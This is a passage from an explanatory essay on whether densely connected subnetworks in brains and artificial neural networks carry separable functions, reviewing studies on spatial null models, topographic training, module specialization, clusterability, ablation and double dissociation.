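Betzel and colleagues dealt with this by changing what counts as chance. The chance baseline inside Q is called a null model. The standard one ignores distance, so it expects as many connections between two regions at opposite ends of the brain as between two neighbors with the same degrees. The replacement sets the chance of a connection between regions i and j at

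P_ij = min(1, α e^(−β D_ij)),

where D_ij is the straight-line distance between the regions. The chance of a connection falls by a constant factor with every extra millimeter. β sets how quickly it falls, α sets the overall level, and the "min" stops the probability from exceeding 1. To choose α and β, the researchers considered only pairs of values that predict the right total number of connections, and took the pair that made the observed wiring most probable. Straight-line distance is a stand-in for the length of the fibers, which the scans can estimate only for connections they detect. For those connections, the two measures have a correlation of about 0.7.

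The earlier network of eight units and one bridge shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose group 1 sits at the left end of a table and group 2 at the right, and every distance is either short (same end) or long (opposite ends). All 12 short pairs are connected, and so is one of the 16 long pairs. The best-fitting distance rule gives every short pair a connection probability of 1 and every long pair a probability of 1/16. It predicts 12 connections inside the groups, which matches the actual number, so the score is zero.

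If we shuffle the units so that each end has two from each group, without changing the connections, being close no longer makes a connection more likely. The rule then fits best when it gives all 28 pairs the same probability, 13/28. It predicts about 5.6 connections inside the groups. There are still 12, so the score is (12 − 5.6)/13, or about 0.49. With the standard baseline, both arrangements score 0.42.

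The corrected score measures whether a group has more connections than its members' closeness would predict, not whether the group is densely connected. The two ends of the table hold two dense groups with a single link between them, even though the corrected score is zero. The uncorrected wiring matters for separating a part from the rest of a system, since a short connection carries signals just as a long one does. The correction helps show why the groups exist, and in particular whether saving wire would be enough to explain them.

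### What changes in the human brain

Betzel and colleagues applied both baselines to a network of 1,014 brain regions, based on scans of 30 people. The standard baseline gave four large modules of 193 to 280 regions each. The distance baseline gave 82 modules, 11 of which were single regions. Thirty-one of the 82 were statistically significant, and together they contained 731 of the 1,014 regions.

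The change of baseline explains only part of the jump from 4 to 82 modules, because the method's resolution setting also changed. Higher settings give smaller modules. The researchers chose the setting at which repeated runs agreed best, which was 1 for the standard baseline and 2.6 for the distance baseline. The standard baseline had a second, lower peak of agreement at 2.1, where it gave 18 modules.

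With either baseline, small modules tended to consist of nearby regions and larger ones covered more of the brain, so comparing modules of the same size is more informative. At a given size, modules found with the distance baseline were more spread out. Their membership also differed. With the standard baseline, regions that handle movement and touch mostly shared modules with one another and with regions involved in attention. With the distance baseline, they were much more likely to share a module with regions of the default mode network, many of which lie along the brain's midline.

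One of the five largest modules is the best evidence that a connected group need not lie in one place. It consists of four separate clusters across the two hemispheres, in parietal, temporal and frontal cortex, and it resembles a network that earlier studies of brain activity had linked to cognitive control. However, its connections are denser than distance predicts but may not be especially dense in absolute terms. In a second set of scans, with 233 regions, no single module matched it, although three small ones together resembled it imperfectly.

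Regions with a common role can also be far apart. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, describe a human language network in the frontal and temporal lobes, and a network for demanding tasks such as arithmetic in the frontal and parietal lobes. Researchers identify these networks by what activates them, which doesn't establish whether the distant regions are densely connected.

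In brains, two neighboring regions are more likely to be connected than two distant ones, so proximity is reasonable but uncertain evidence of a connection. Inferring proximity from connections is less reliable, because the members of a densely connected group may be spread across the brain.

### Giving positions to artificial units

A unit's place in most artificial networks is only an index number, so asking whether such a network is spatially modular is meaningless until someone assigns positions to the units. A person could choose those positions after training to make the neatest picture, without changing any connections.

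Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, assigned the positions before training and then charged the network for length. In their method, brain-inspired modular training, the quantity that training minimizes is roughly

error on the task + λ × Σ (length of connection × size of weight),

where λ sets how heavily wiring counts. Every so often, the procedure also swaps units within a layer, along with their weights, if that shortens the wiring. What the researchers built in was thus a position for every unit and a price for distance. They did not build in any groups.

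Groups still appeared, at least to the eye. A network trained to compute two formulas, one from inputs 2 and 4 and the other from inputs 1 and 3, split into two parallel strands. On another small problem, penalizing weights without regard to connection length produced a sparse network that did not look modular. The researchers judged modularity from diagrams and did not report Q. They also trained a network to add numbers modulo 59 (as on a clock with 59 hours), and it formed three visible strands. Disabling any one strand cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The strands looked separate, but the network combined their outputs, like votes, to produce each answer.

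These networks were tiny, and the penalty on wiring somewhat reduced their performance. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, and the error on one formula rose about tenfold, though from a very low level.

In a follow-up, *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) tested whether units with similar roles would gather in one place. They trained a recurrent network with 400 units arranged on a square grid to do 20 tasks modeled on animal experiments. They clustered the important units by which tasks each unit's activity varied with, then measured how far each cluster spread across the grid and how many units had no neighbor from their own cluster. With a penalty on connection length, the clusters were significantly more compact than in 10,000 random shuffles of the units. With a penalty on weights that ignored length, or with no penalty, they were no more compact than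 the shuffles, so units can come to share a role without being near one another.

The paper calls this result "anatomical modularity", which its abstract defines as functional clusters that lie together and have strong connections among themselves. That definition combines the spatial and connectivity senses, but the two measures just described only measure location. The evidence on connections is less direct. Weights mostly shrank with distance, but a second peak of fairly strong connections appeared at around 0.6 of the grid's width. The researchers suspect that these connections run between modules.

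### Does a price on distance raise Q?

Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, computed Q for spatially embedded recurrent networks, a design that Jascha Achterberg and colleagues published in 2023. Each network has 100 units at fixed points in a three-dimensional box. The penalty on a connection is its weight multiplied by its length and by the "communicability" of the two units, which measures how easily signals can travel between them by all possible routes. The comparison networks have a penalty on weights only.

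One set of networks had to remember a goal on a small grid and later pick the option closer to it. Another set, whose units fired in spikes like real neurons, had to recognize spoken digits. On both tasks, the networks whose units had positions reached a higher Q. But Q also rose during training in the comparison networks, where position played no part. A general pressure to keep weights small was enough to produce some modularity in the connectivity sense.

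The units' positions did change the kind of modularity. In the spatial networks, longer connections tended to be weaker, with a correlation between weight and length of −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end. The comparison networks showed no such relation. But even in the spatial networks, length accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the weights at the end of training, so the distance between two units would be a poor predictor of how strongly they were connected.

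These results don't show whether length or communicability raised Q, because the penalty combines the two. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*. They gave 312 units the real coordinates of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and compared eleven versions of the network on three decision tasks. The versions with the highest Q, about 0.4 to 0.5, all used the real coordinates and the combined penalty. Weakly constrained versions stayed near 0.1.

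Penalizing connection length doesn't guarantee a high Q, and the three tasks didn't require one. In one version of the network, the researchers kept the real coordinates and the length penalty but handled communicability separately, pushing its overall distribution toward that of the mouse's wiring. This version learned the tasks slightly better than the corresponding network with the combined penalty, reaching accuracies of 98.5%, 88.0% and 95.1% against 91.7%, 86.5% and 94.8%, although its connections were much less modular.

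*Paying the price for reach* (2025) varied both the size of recurrent networks and the penalty on distance. It also found that penalizing distance leads to modular wiring, but the best level of penalty depended on the number of units, so a penalty that suits 100 units may not suit a much larger network.

### Maps without wiring

Most larger models whose units have positions come from a different line of work, on topographic networks. Researchers lay the units out on a sheet and encourage a brain-like map, in which neighboring units respond to similar things. *Topoformer* (2025) does this by building local connections into the attention layers of a language model (the layers that combine information from different words). This restriction on connections produces maps in every layer with little loss of performance, much as pressure to keep wiring short may do in the brain.

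Other topographic models develop maps without restricting connections. AlKhamissi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an existing model that handles text, images and sound, and trained it further with an extra loss term that rewards a match between how strongly two units' activity is correlated and how close the units are on the sheet. The resulting model, Topo-Omni, has clusters that respond most to particular kinds of input, such as faces, scenes or speech. The face cluster has 339 units, and its average responses to ten kinds of picture correlate at 0.88 with those of the human face area.

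AlKhamissi and colleagues describe this kind of smoothness as a convenient proxy for keeping wires short. The proxy is loose because the extra term depends on functional connectivity, not on the connections themselves. The researchers also note that the model leaves out the brain's long-range wiring. Topo-Omni is therefore a test of the spatial sense of modularity, with some tests of function, but it provides little evidence about whether its clusters are densely connected.

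The layout may matter little. The researchers trained a version of the same model without the spatial term, and its units matched human response profiles about as well as the original's. The two versions were also almost equally good at predicting activity in the human face area (correlations of 0.742 and 0.740 for one part of it) and at answering questions about images and sounds (43.8% and 43.7% correct). The main difference was where the units were located. Someone who saw only the maps of the units would call one model modular and the other not, despite their similar performance.

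Topographic training can produce only a weak spatial map. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) arranged units on a 16-by-24 sheet and measured the distance between the 16 most active for a given class. These units were only 6.1% closer together after strong topographic training than after ordinary training. *TopoNets* (2025) found clearer structure in a topographic language model, including clusters of units that differ in how they weigh earlier text. Both findings concern where units with particular responses lie, and the density of their connections would have to be measured separately.

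### Why ordinary training lacks the brain's reason

*Seeing is Believing* conjectures that brains are so much more modular than artificial networks because moving a neuron changes the length of its connections, whereas swapping units within a layer of an artificial network changes neither its error nor the usual penalties on its weights. This is a good explanation for artificial networks' lack of spatial modularity, because if all arrangements of the same units are equally good, training doesn't favor a spatially modular one.

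The fact that units can be swapped without changing a network's output is a poor explanation for a lack of dense groups, because swapping them doesn't change the modularity score Q either. For separate groups to form, something has to penalize connections between groups more than connections within them. Distance does this in a brain, where each neuron has room for only a limited number of close neighbors. Standard training, if it penalizes connections at all, does so by the size of the weight, regardless of which units the connection joins.

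Sheeran and colleagues' comparison networks suggest that such a penalty can still produce some grouping, so an ordinary network may turn out to be modular in the connectivity sense. But the brain's tidy map gives us little reason to expect this. The map is evidence about the brain's wiring because the same pressure to keep connections short shapes both. A language model trained in the usual way has no map and no such pressure, so finding out whether it has densely connected groups requires examining its weights.

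## Does a densely connected subnetwork have a function of its own?

Even if someone examines a network's weights and finds densely connected groups of units, Ngo's plan also requires that those groups be the parts whose loss impairs particular functions. The eight-unit network shows that they might not be, because the same wiring could give each group its own task or make both groups necessary for every task. But that network is a made-up example, and densely connected groups could still usually have functions of their own.

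Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether densely connected groups have separate functions, under conditions that should favor it. They built networks and set exactly how modular each was in the connectivity sense, trained them on a task that divides naturally in two, and measured whether each densely connected group handled one half.

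### Two digits and one bit

Each network has two modules of 25 units. The units within a module all connect to one another, and activity circulates for a few time steps before the network produces its output. Each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. If the digits are both even or both odd, the correct output is the first digit, and otherwise it is the second. For example, the correct output for a 0 and a 3 is 3.

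The modules have to cooperate, but they need to exchange very little information. Each can recognize its own digit and pass the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. This task should therefore be as likely as any to lead two groups of units to divide the work.

The researchers varied p, the fraction of the possible connections between the modules that actually exist. With n units in each module, there are 2n² connections inside the modules and 2pn² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). The modules are equal in size, so the share expected inside by chance is one half. This gives

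Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = ½ (1 − p)/(1 + p).

| p | Connections in each direction (out of 625) | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

Q cannot exceed 0.5 here, and its scale is very compressed near that maximum. Cutting the connections between the modules from 62 to 1 in each direction could greatly change what information they can exchange, but it raises Q by less than 0.1.

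Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. The first is probing. They froze the trained network and trained a small new one to identify a digit from the activity of only one module. If the module is specialized, the new network can identify that module's own digit but not the other. The second is ablation. They trained a new readout to identify both digits from both modules, then silenced one module to see which digit the readout could no longer identify. The third is a correlation. If a module responds only to its own digit, its activity should stay much the same when that digit is fixed and the other one changes.

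They rescaled each measure so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect score. A module's specialization is its score for one digit minus its score for the other. Suppose a probe identifies a module's own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 60% of the time. Chance is 10%, so the rescaled scores are 0.89 and 0.56, and the difference is 0.33. If the other module has the same two scores with the digits swapped, the whole network also scores 0.33. The network would score 1 if the probe always identified each module's own digit and identified the other digit only at chance.

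The ablation measure comes closest to the functional sense of modularity, because silencing each module in turn could produce a double dissociation. But this test uses a new readout, so it shows where information about each digit is available, not which parts the original network relies on. A module could carry information about the other digit that the network never uses.

### How few connections are few enough?

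Specialization increased with Q on all three measures, but it was still weak in networks with a Q above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the ceiling. The earlier paper by Béna and Goodman, which used modules of 100 units and partly different measures, gives explicit thresholds. Two measures began to rise only when p fell below 0.01 (a Q above 0.49). The third rose substantially once p fell to about 0.11 (a Q of about 0.4). Networks with a Q of 0.35 could have little or no specialization.

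Even the networks with very few connections between modules are not a clear success, because they did the task badly. In the 25-unit version, accuracy rose with p, and Béna and Goodman report in their supplement that the sparsest networks were right only about 60% of the time. A network that recognized both digits perfectly but had to guess which one to report would be right about half the time, so the networks with the most specialized modules had barely learned to combine the modules' results.

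When there are more connections, training doesn't find the tidy solution of sending only one bit, because nothing in training rewards it, even though one bit is enough. A network with 62 connections can send much more, and nothing in training keeps information about one module's digit out of the other module.

Some networks divided the work differently. When each module had its own output and the more confident one decided the answer, the network often came to rely on one module for most decisions, while the other supplied context. The deciding module needed information about both digits, so it scored low on specialization. Béna and Goodman accept that this division of work is arguably a kind of specialization that their measures miss. But it wouldn't help an engineer who wanted to delete the ability to recognize one digit and keep the other.

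Q was also only one of several influences on specialization. With separate inputs, the number of connections between the modules mattered most. When both modules received both digits, specialization was weaker and depended mainly on module size, appearing when the modules were so small that one could not recognize both digits by itself. Specialization was stronger when the two inputs were letters from separate sets. It was also stronger when both modules fed into a single shared output, and the modules then did not have to be so small to specialize. If the two digits were often the same, the modules did not specialize, because each digit gave a lot of information about the other.

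A large language model resembles the less favorable cases because its units all draw on the same text, and the subjects and skills in that text are far from independent. Results from networks of 50 units are weak evidence about such a model, but they give no reason to expect that a moderate Q will be enough at a larger scale.

Specialization also changed from one time step to the next. With steady images and many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. With noisy images, each step brought new information to share, and specialization kept falling. In another version, the digits appeared at random moments. While only one digit was visible, both modules specialized in it, even the one meant to handle the other digit. Once both were visible, each module specialized in its own digit before the specialization faded again. Someone who measured the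 modules only once could therefore assign them a function that they would no longer have two steps later.

The researchers note that Q may not be the best measure of structure, and that they looked for functions only in the two groups they had built. Some other set of units could perform a function, and researchers have reported separable functions in networks with no densely connected groups. The experiment shows that dense groups don't guarantee separate functions. It doesn't show how often the two occur together in larger systems. The most encouraging evidence on that comes from brains.

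### Brain modules that seem to work alone

Bertolero, Yeo and D'Esposito (2015), in *The modular and integrative functional architecture of the human brain*, compared a map of the brain's modules with a map of its functions. For the first map, they scanned 24 healthy people at rest, linked the regions whose activity was most strongly correlated, and searched for densely linked groups. One way of dividing the brain into regions gave 11 modules. For the second map, they took 9,208 experiments on 77 kinds of task from BrainMap, a database of published brain-imaging results. They used a statistical model to infer a set of basic functions, which tasks used each function, and where in the brain each function produced activity.

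The two maps matched fairly well. Their agreement was between 0.41 and 0.60, depending on how the researchers divided the brain into regions, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By comparison, a single person's modules agreed with the group's at 0.41 on average. Two of the inferred functions fell mainly in the same module, so the match was not one to one. Tasks that used more functions also involved more modules, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.81.

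Bertolero and colleagues then tested whether the modules work independently. If they do, a region deep inside one module shouldn't become more active just because other modules are active too. The researchers separated "local" regions, whose links are mostly within their own module, from "connector" regions, whose links are spread over many modules. Connector regions were more active in tasks that used more functions, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.64. Local regions were not more active in those tasks in any of the five versions of the analysis.

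Follow-up analyses suggested that activity rose in the connectors without falling in the local regions. The local regions had appeared to become less active, probably because the researchers divided each region's activity by the average over all active regions in the task, so a rise in the connectors would make activity elsewhere look lower. The researchers concluded that each module carries out a distinct function relatively autonomously, while connectors integrate the results and coordinate the modules.

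This is the best evidence from brains that densely connected groups have functions of their own. But the modules come from functional connectivity, not physical wiring. Bertolero and colleagues say their links are not a direct proxy for anatomical connections, though anatomy largely constrains them. Liu, Luppi and colleagues compared ways to compute functional connectivity, and their results suggest that anatomy constrains it less tightly than that.

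Both maps are also based on activity. Regions whose activity rises and falls together while a person rests tend to be active together during tasks, and this alone would produce much of the agreement between the maps. Applying the result to an AI system's weights would require a further link from wiring to correlated activity, and Béna and Goodman's networks are a reason not to assume that link.

Steady activity in local regions also doesn't show that a module can be removed or that it is unaffected by the others. In the example of the light and the tone, the light could bias group 2's answer without making group 2 any more active.

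Bertolero and colleagues cite a double dissociation from an earlier study of brain damage. Damage to a region in either of two modules caused dysfunction only in that module. However, "dysfunction" here meant a loss of functional connectivity. The finding suggests that one module's correlations can be damaged while the other's stay intact, but it does not show that a patient loses one ability and keeps another.

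### Clusters in networks that nobody divided

In artificial networks, researchers can start from the connections. Filan, Casper and colleagues looked for groups in image classifiers that had not been designed to have them, in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), part of the line of work that Ngo cited. They treated large positive and large negative weights as equally strong connections. Because they used only the weights, they measured modularity only in the connectivity sense.

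Their score is the normalized cut, a quantity related to Q. It adds up the share of each group's total connection weight that leads outside the group, so a low score means clear groups. In the eight-unit network, 1 of each group's 13 connection ends belongs to the bridge, so the score is 1/13 + 1/13, or about 0.15. The researchers divided their networks into 12 groups. Before training, the simplest networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so on average about 86% of a group's connection weight led outside it.

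Training usually lowered the score. But a few very large weights could lower it without any interesting organization, so Filan and colleagues compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, had clearer groups than almost all of their shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks varied. Those trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, often had clearer groups than all 50 of their shuffled copies, while many mid-sized networks did no better than theirs.

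The researchers suspected that groups form because different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks on pairs of images placed side by side. In one task, both images belonged to the same class, and the network had to name it. In the other, the classes were unrelated, and the network had to add the two class numbers and give the last digit of the sum. The second task rewards handling each image separately, and networks trained on it had clearer groups relative to their shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms. This is mixed support at best for the researchers' explanation, and they had not yet checked what any group did.

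Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) carried out that check in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They found clusters by the same method, cut them into single-layer slices, and disabled one slice at a time. For comparison, they disabled 19 random sets of units of the same size from the same layer. If clusters are functional parts, disabling one should reduce performance more than disabling a random set, and should affect some abilities more than others.

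The first prediction was partly right. More clusters were unusually important to the network's accuracy than chance would predict, but the average cluster was sometimes less important than a random set. In a large network trained on ImageNet, removing a typical cluster did roughly 50% more damage than removing a random set. In a mid-sized network trained on smaller pictures, it did only about half as much damage as removing a random set.

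The second prediction matters more for the functional sense, and it failed. Hod and colleagues measured how unevenly the damage was spread across image classes. If one cluster recognized birds and another recognized trucks, removing the first should mostly affect birds. On average, the damage was more evenly spread than when random sets of units were removed. This held for every network and every way of finding clusters, including the large network where clusters did more damage overall. An engineer who wanted to remove one class and keep the rest would have done no better with these clusters than with units picked at random.

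A cluster's function may not be specific to one class of image. It might detect fur or curved edges, which many classes share, so removing it would hurt performance on all of them. Hod and colleagues tested this by creating images that excited a whole cluster at once. They found that clusters responded to common features more consistently than random sets did. For clusters based on weights, the average advantage was only about a fifth at best, and in one network the random sets were more consistent. Clusters based on correlated activity sometimes did much better, but units whose activity is correlated should be easy to excite with one image. Selectivity for a shared feature also doesn't show what the network would lose without the cluster.

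The contrast between features and classes may reflect a more general fact, that units can respond to similar inputs without contributing to similar outputs. Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, grouped units by "upstream" information from the network's inputs and by "downstream" information about its outputs. The upstream methods mostly produced similar groups to one another, as did the downstream methods, but the upstream groups were quite different from the downstream ones. There may therefore be no single set of functional parts for the connections to reveal. The downstream groups are the relevant ones for deleting an ability.

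The same team later summarized its work more confidently. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) states that image classifiers are often highly clusterable and locally specialized, meaning that they have densely connected groups that perform subtasks. The team's earlier tests support a more limited claim. Hod and colleagues describe their method as a way to screen a network for groups that deserve a closer look, and they acknowledge that it doesn't identify what any group does. They also tested only slices of clusters, so a cluster that spans several layers could have a function that no single slice reveals.

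### Drawing the boundaries in advance

If training doesn't reliably produce groups with their own functions, engineers can impose the groups. The mildest way is to restrict the wiring. *Branch Specialization*, an article in the online journal *Distill*, reports that when designers split some layers of an image network into parallel branches, related functions tend to gather in the same branch, although nobody assigns them. It also reports evidence that similar groupings exist in networks without branches, and that branches only make them explicit. These findings fit Ngo's hope better than Béna and Goodman's result does. But they concern where related units gather, and the branches would still have to pass an ablation test to count as having functions of their own.

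Mixture-of-experts models are divided by design into subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses which ones run on each input. They are used mainly because they let a model have many more weights without doing more computation for each input. An expert is easy to find and switch off, but that doesn't mean it has a distinct function. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) point out in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that a network can have separate modules that store the same information.

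Rossigneux and Haroun tried to get specialized modules without a separate router. They divided a 512-unit layer of an image classifier into four modules and kept only the most active module on for each image. One term added to the training objective rewarded the network for having one module clearly more active than the others on each image, and another rewarded it for using all four modules equally over many images. Neither term used the images' labels.

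The modules came to specialize in different kinds of image, such as dogs or vehicles. Classes from the same broad category shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. On a measure of how much information the winning module gives about an image's class, the competing modules scored 0.65 out of a maximum of about 1.39 for four modules. The same groups of units in an ordinary network scored 0.04. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 57.8% compared with 58.8% for the ordinary network.

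They also tested the connectivity sense directly. Following a method by Golechha and colleagues, they trained a version of the network with a penalty on weights between preset groups, which concentrated each group's connections within it. Its groups scored only 0.05, barely more than in the ordinary network, so by this measure dense wiring produced almost no specialization.

Ablation gives a different picture. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that responded to it most often, then disabled each module and compared the loss of accuracy on its own classes with the loss on all the others. These are the results for the same layer, in percentage points:

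| Network | Loss on the module's own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing modules | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Weights concentrated within groups | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary network | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |

The network with dense groups had the most selective damage, while the competing modules were hardly better than arbitrary groups of units in the ordinary network. In the next layer, damage was most selective in the competing modules, with a difference of 18.2 points, compared with 13.9 for the dense groups and 6.8 for the ordinary network. This is some of the more direct evidence that dense wiring can help to separate functions. Its main weakness is that the classes were very unevenly divided among the dense groups. In the second layer, they were distributed as if there were fewer than two groups instead of four. The damage also always impaired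 the other classes.

These results show that whether a module appears to have its own function depends on the measure. A module's activity can be used to predict an image's class even if disabling the module does little selective damage, and the reverse can also happen. Ngo's proposal depends on whether disabling a module does selective damage.

The competing modules also have functions without being densely connected. All the units of a module are in the same layer, so they have no connections to one another. Whatever separate roles the modules acquired came from competition during training.

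Competition did make the modules able to work alone. But a variant kept the competition terms and left all four modules switched on during training. Its modules still came to favor different classes, but they became dependent on one another and performed poorly when only the winner was on. A part can therefore have a recognizable specialty and still be of little use by itself. This is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes to run or inspect one part of a network separately, and a map of the parts' specialties would not reveal it.

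For comparison, Rossigneux and Haroun trained a version with a learned router, like the one in a mixture-of-experts model. With four modules, it was about as accurate as the competing modules and nearly as specialized. With 16, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, while the competing modules stayed at 56.8%. They worked on a small scale, dividing only one to three layers into modules, and don't claim to have made a whole network modular.

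In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models. They divided the layers of an existing model into four experts, each corresponding to a well-studied brain network, such as those for language, logic and social reasoning. They then trained the experts in stages to perform their intended roles. They report that removing an expert substantially reduces performance, and they take this as evidence that the experts are causally meaningful.

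AlKhamissi and colleagues also borrowed tests that neuroscientists use to locate these networks in people. The test for language picked out units in the language expert, and the test for demanding problems mainly picked out the logic expert. The test for reasoning about other people's minds did not pick out the social expert. They attribute this to the small set of examples in that test.

Such a model could be quite useful to an engineer who wants to remove social reasoning and keep logic, if removing an expert really is that selective. But people chose its four functions and trained the experts to perform them. Its success would show that the brain is a good source of designs, as Salatiello argued, but would be little evidence about whether a language model trained in the usual way contains four such parts. The model also covers only functions that somebody named in advance, and a developer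 is unlikely to give deception its own expert.

### Following signals past the first connection

Dense groups so often lack their own functions possibly because Q counts single connections, while a network's computation runs along chains of them. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, propose that modularity in the connectivity sense leads to modularity in the functional sense only if these chains also stay within groups.

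A count of connections can overstate or understate how much one group can affect another. Suppose a unit in group 1 sends the same signal to two units in group 2, which pass it on to a third unit with weights of +1 and −1. Two connections cross the boundary, and both lower Q, but the signals cancel at the third unit. The AI Safety Camp team had the same problem with turning weights into a graph. Conversely, the single bridge in the eight-unit network looks negligible, but it lets a signal from any unit in group 1 reach any unit in group 2 in at most three steps.

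Sharma and colleagues' measure adds up all the routes from each input to each output. For a single route, it multiplies the weights along the way, so that positive and negative routes can cancel. If W is the table of all the weights in the network, the sum over routes with k connections is given by the kth power of W. The full measure is

R = Σ_k (αW*)^k,

where W* is W scaled down so that the sum stays under control, and α, which they set to 0.8, makes longer routes count for less. The sum runs from k = 2, the shortest route from an input through the network to an output, up to the longest route that the task's time steps allow.

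They tried this on small recurrent networks with 16 inputs in four groups of four. In the simplest task, the network had to average the noisy signals within each group, so information from different groups should not mix. One can work out the ideal pattern of influence from inputs to outputs. R had a correlation of 0.99 with this pattern, while the weights among the internal units had a correlation of only 0.24. For three other tasks, which combined the groups by subtraction, addition or multiplication, the correlations were between 0.92 and 0.99 for R and between 0.03 and 0.19 for the raw weights.

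The comparison is probably biased against the weights. Inputs and outputs have a fixed order, but internal units don't, so a network could have four completely separate groups of internal units and still get a low score if those units were listed out of order. A search for the highest Q would find such groups whatever the order, but the researchers did not report one. The result therefore shows that paths reveal how a network routes information, but not that the internal weights have no groups.

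The measure can also separate routes by length, which helps with the problem that functions change over time. An input that arrives two steps before the answer must travel along four connections to affect that answer. When the researchers alternated useful signals with pure noise, the routes whose lengths matched the timing of the useful signals showed the expected groups, while the other routes showed only weak traces of them.

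The condition suggests why even a few connections between modules have such a large effect in Béna and Goodman's networks. All the units in a module connect to one another, so whatever crosses the boundary can spread through the whole module at the next step. The task would be impossible if no path crossed the boundary, so "respecting the boundary" has to mean that the paths carry little besides the one bit that the other module needs. Whether they do depends on the size and sign of the weights as well as the number of connections, so two networks with the same p and the same Q could differ in this respect.

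Sharma and colleagues have not tested the condition. They propose it in their discussion as a possible explanation of Béna and Goodman's findings, and suggest computing R for networks with different degrees of modularity. Their own tasks all had groups built into them, and R models a network as a leaky cascade of signals, which may describe other systems less well. To apply R to a language model, someone would first have to decide what counts as a unit or a connection in an architecture where the links between words change with every sentence.

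## Does selective damage show that a network has separate parts?

Ngo finds the evidence from brain lesions compelling. One injury can take away face recognition and another can take away object recognition, so it is natural to suppose that the brain has a part for each. This means supposing more than functional modularity, namely that each function has its own units, which lie in their own region or form their own densely connected group.

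### From two patients to two components

A single patient is weak evidence of separate parts. Suppose damage to the temporal lobes leaves someone able to tell objects apart by touch but not by sight. The temporal lobes might serve only vision, or they might serve both senses but damage disrupts vision more easily. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, traces the standard remedy to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 asked for a second patient, with damage somewhere else, who could tell objects apart by sight but not by touch. Teuber coined the term "double dissociation" for such a pair of cases.

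Because the two patients had damage in different places, Teuber could draw a conclusion about where functions lie, which is the spatial sense. Later psychologists dropped the requirement that the damage be in different places and drew conclusions about components of the mind, wherever those might be in the brain. In the leading memory model of the 1960s, for example, all new information passed through a short-term store on its way to long-term memory. That model could explain the patient HM, who could repeat six digits after brain surgery but could not remember new events. It could not explain KF, who recalled only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Psychologists came to favor models with a second route into long-term memory.

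Two patients with opposite problems are still not always enough to show that two tasks depend on separate components, as the psychologist Tim Shallice showed in 1988. Suppose one component performs both tasks, and performance on task 1 holds up until the damage is severe, while performance on task 2 gets steadily worse. A patient with modest damage might score 95% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, and a patient with severe damage might score 10% and 30%. The first patient does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the second does the reverse, even though there is only one component. Shallice's solution was to require that the first patient score higher than the second on task 1, and that the second score higher than the first on task 2. Different amounts of damage to one component cannot produce that result if more damage never improves performance.

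Even then, we can conclude at most that each system has at least one subsystem the other lacks, a conclusion Bergeron takes from the psychologist Max Coltheart. Davies adds that this is an inference to the best explanation, not a deduction, and describes another way the same evidence could arise. Suppose both tasks use the same two components, but task 1 relies more on the first and task 2 relies more on the second. Partial damage to either component will mainly hurt the task that relies on it more, although neither task has a component of its own.

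Shallice also gave an example with no distinct components. One patient has a blind spot 9 degrees from the center of vision, and another has one at 15 degrees. Each can see where the other cannot, but nobody would say that the brain has a module for each angle. The same can happen in the earlier ring of 100 units, each connected to its nearest neighbors, if each unit responds to a different point in view. Silencing ten neighboring units leaves a gap in one place, and silencing the ten opposite them leaves a gap in another. The ring shows a double dissociation even though it has no natural groups, so modularity in the functional sense does not imply modularity in the connectivity sense.

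If patients always lose two abilities together, we also can't safely infer that the abilities depend on the same component. They may depend on separate components that lie so close together in the brain that any stroke destroys both. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes the effects of systematically damaging a simple electrical system, and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically won't reveal what its modules are.

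### Networks that dissociate without a part for each task

The best-known counterexample is a network that the psychologist David Plaut reported in 1995, building on an earlier model by Plaut and Shallice. It learned to read 40 words by way of their meanings. As Bullinaria describes it in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, 32 letter units send signals through 10 intermediate units to 98 units that represent features of a word's meaning. These meaning units also exchange signals with 10 "clean-up" units, and this loop turns a rough first approximation of the meaning into an exact one. Further layers produce the pronunciation.

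Plaut gave concrete words more features than abstract ones, so the clean-up loop became better at recovering the meanings of concrete words, while abstract words depended more on an accurate first estimate of their meaning. Removing 20% of the connections from the letter units therefore severely impaired the reading of abstract words and relatively spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired the reading of concrete words more. Both patterns occurred even though every connection helps to process both kinds of word.

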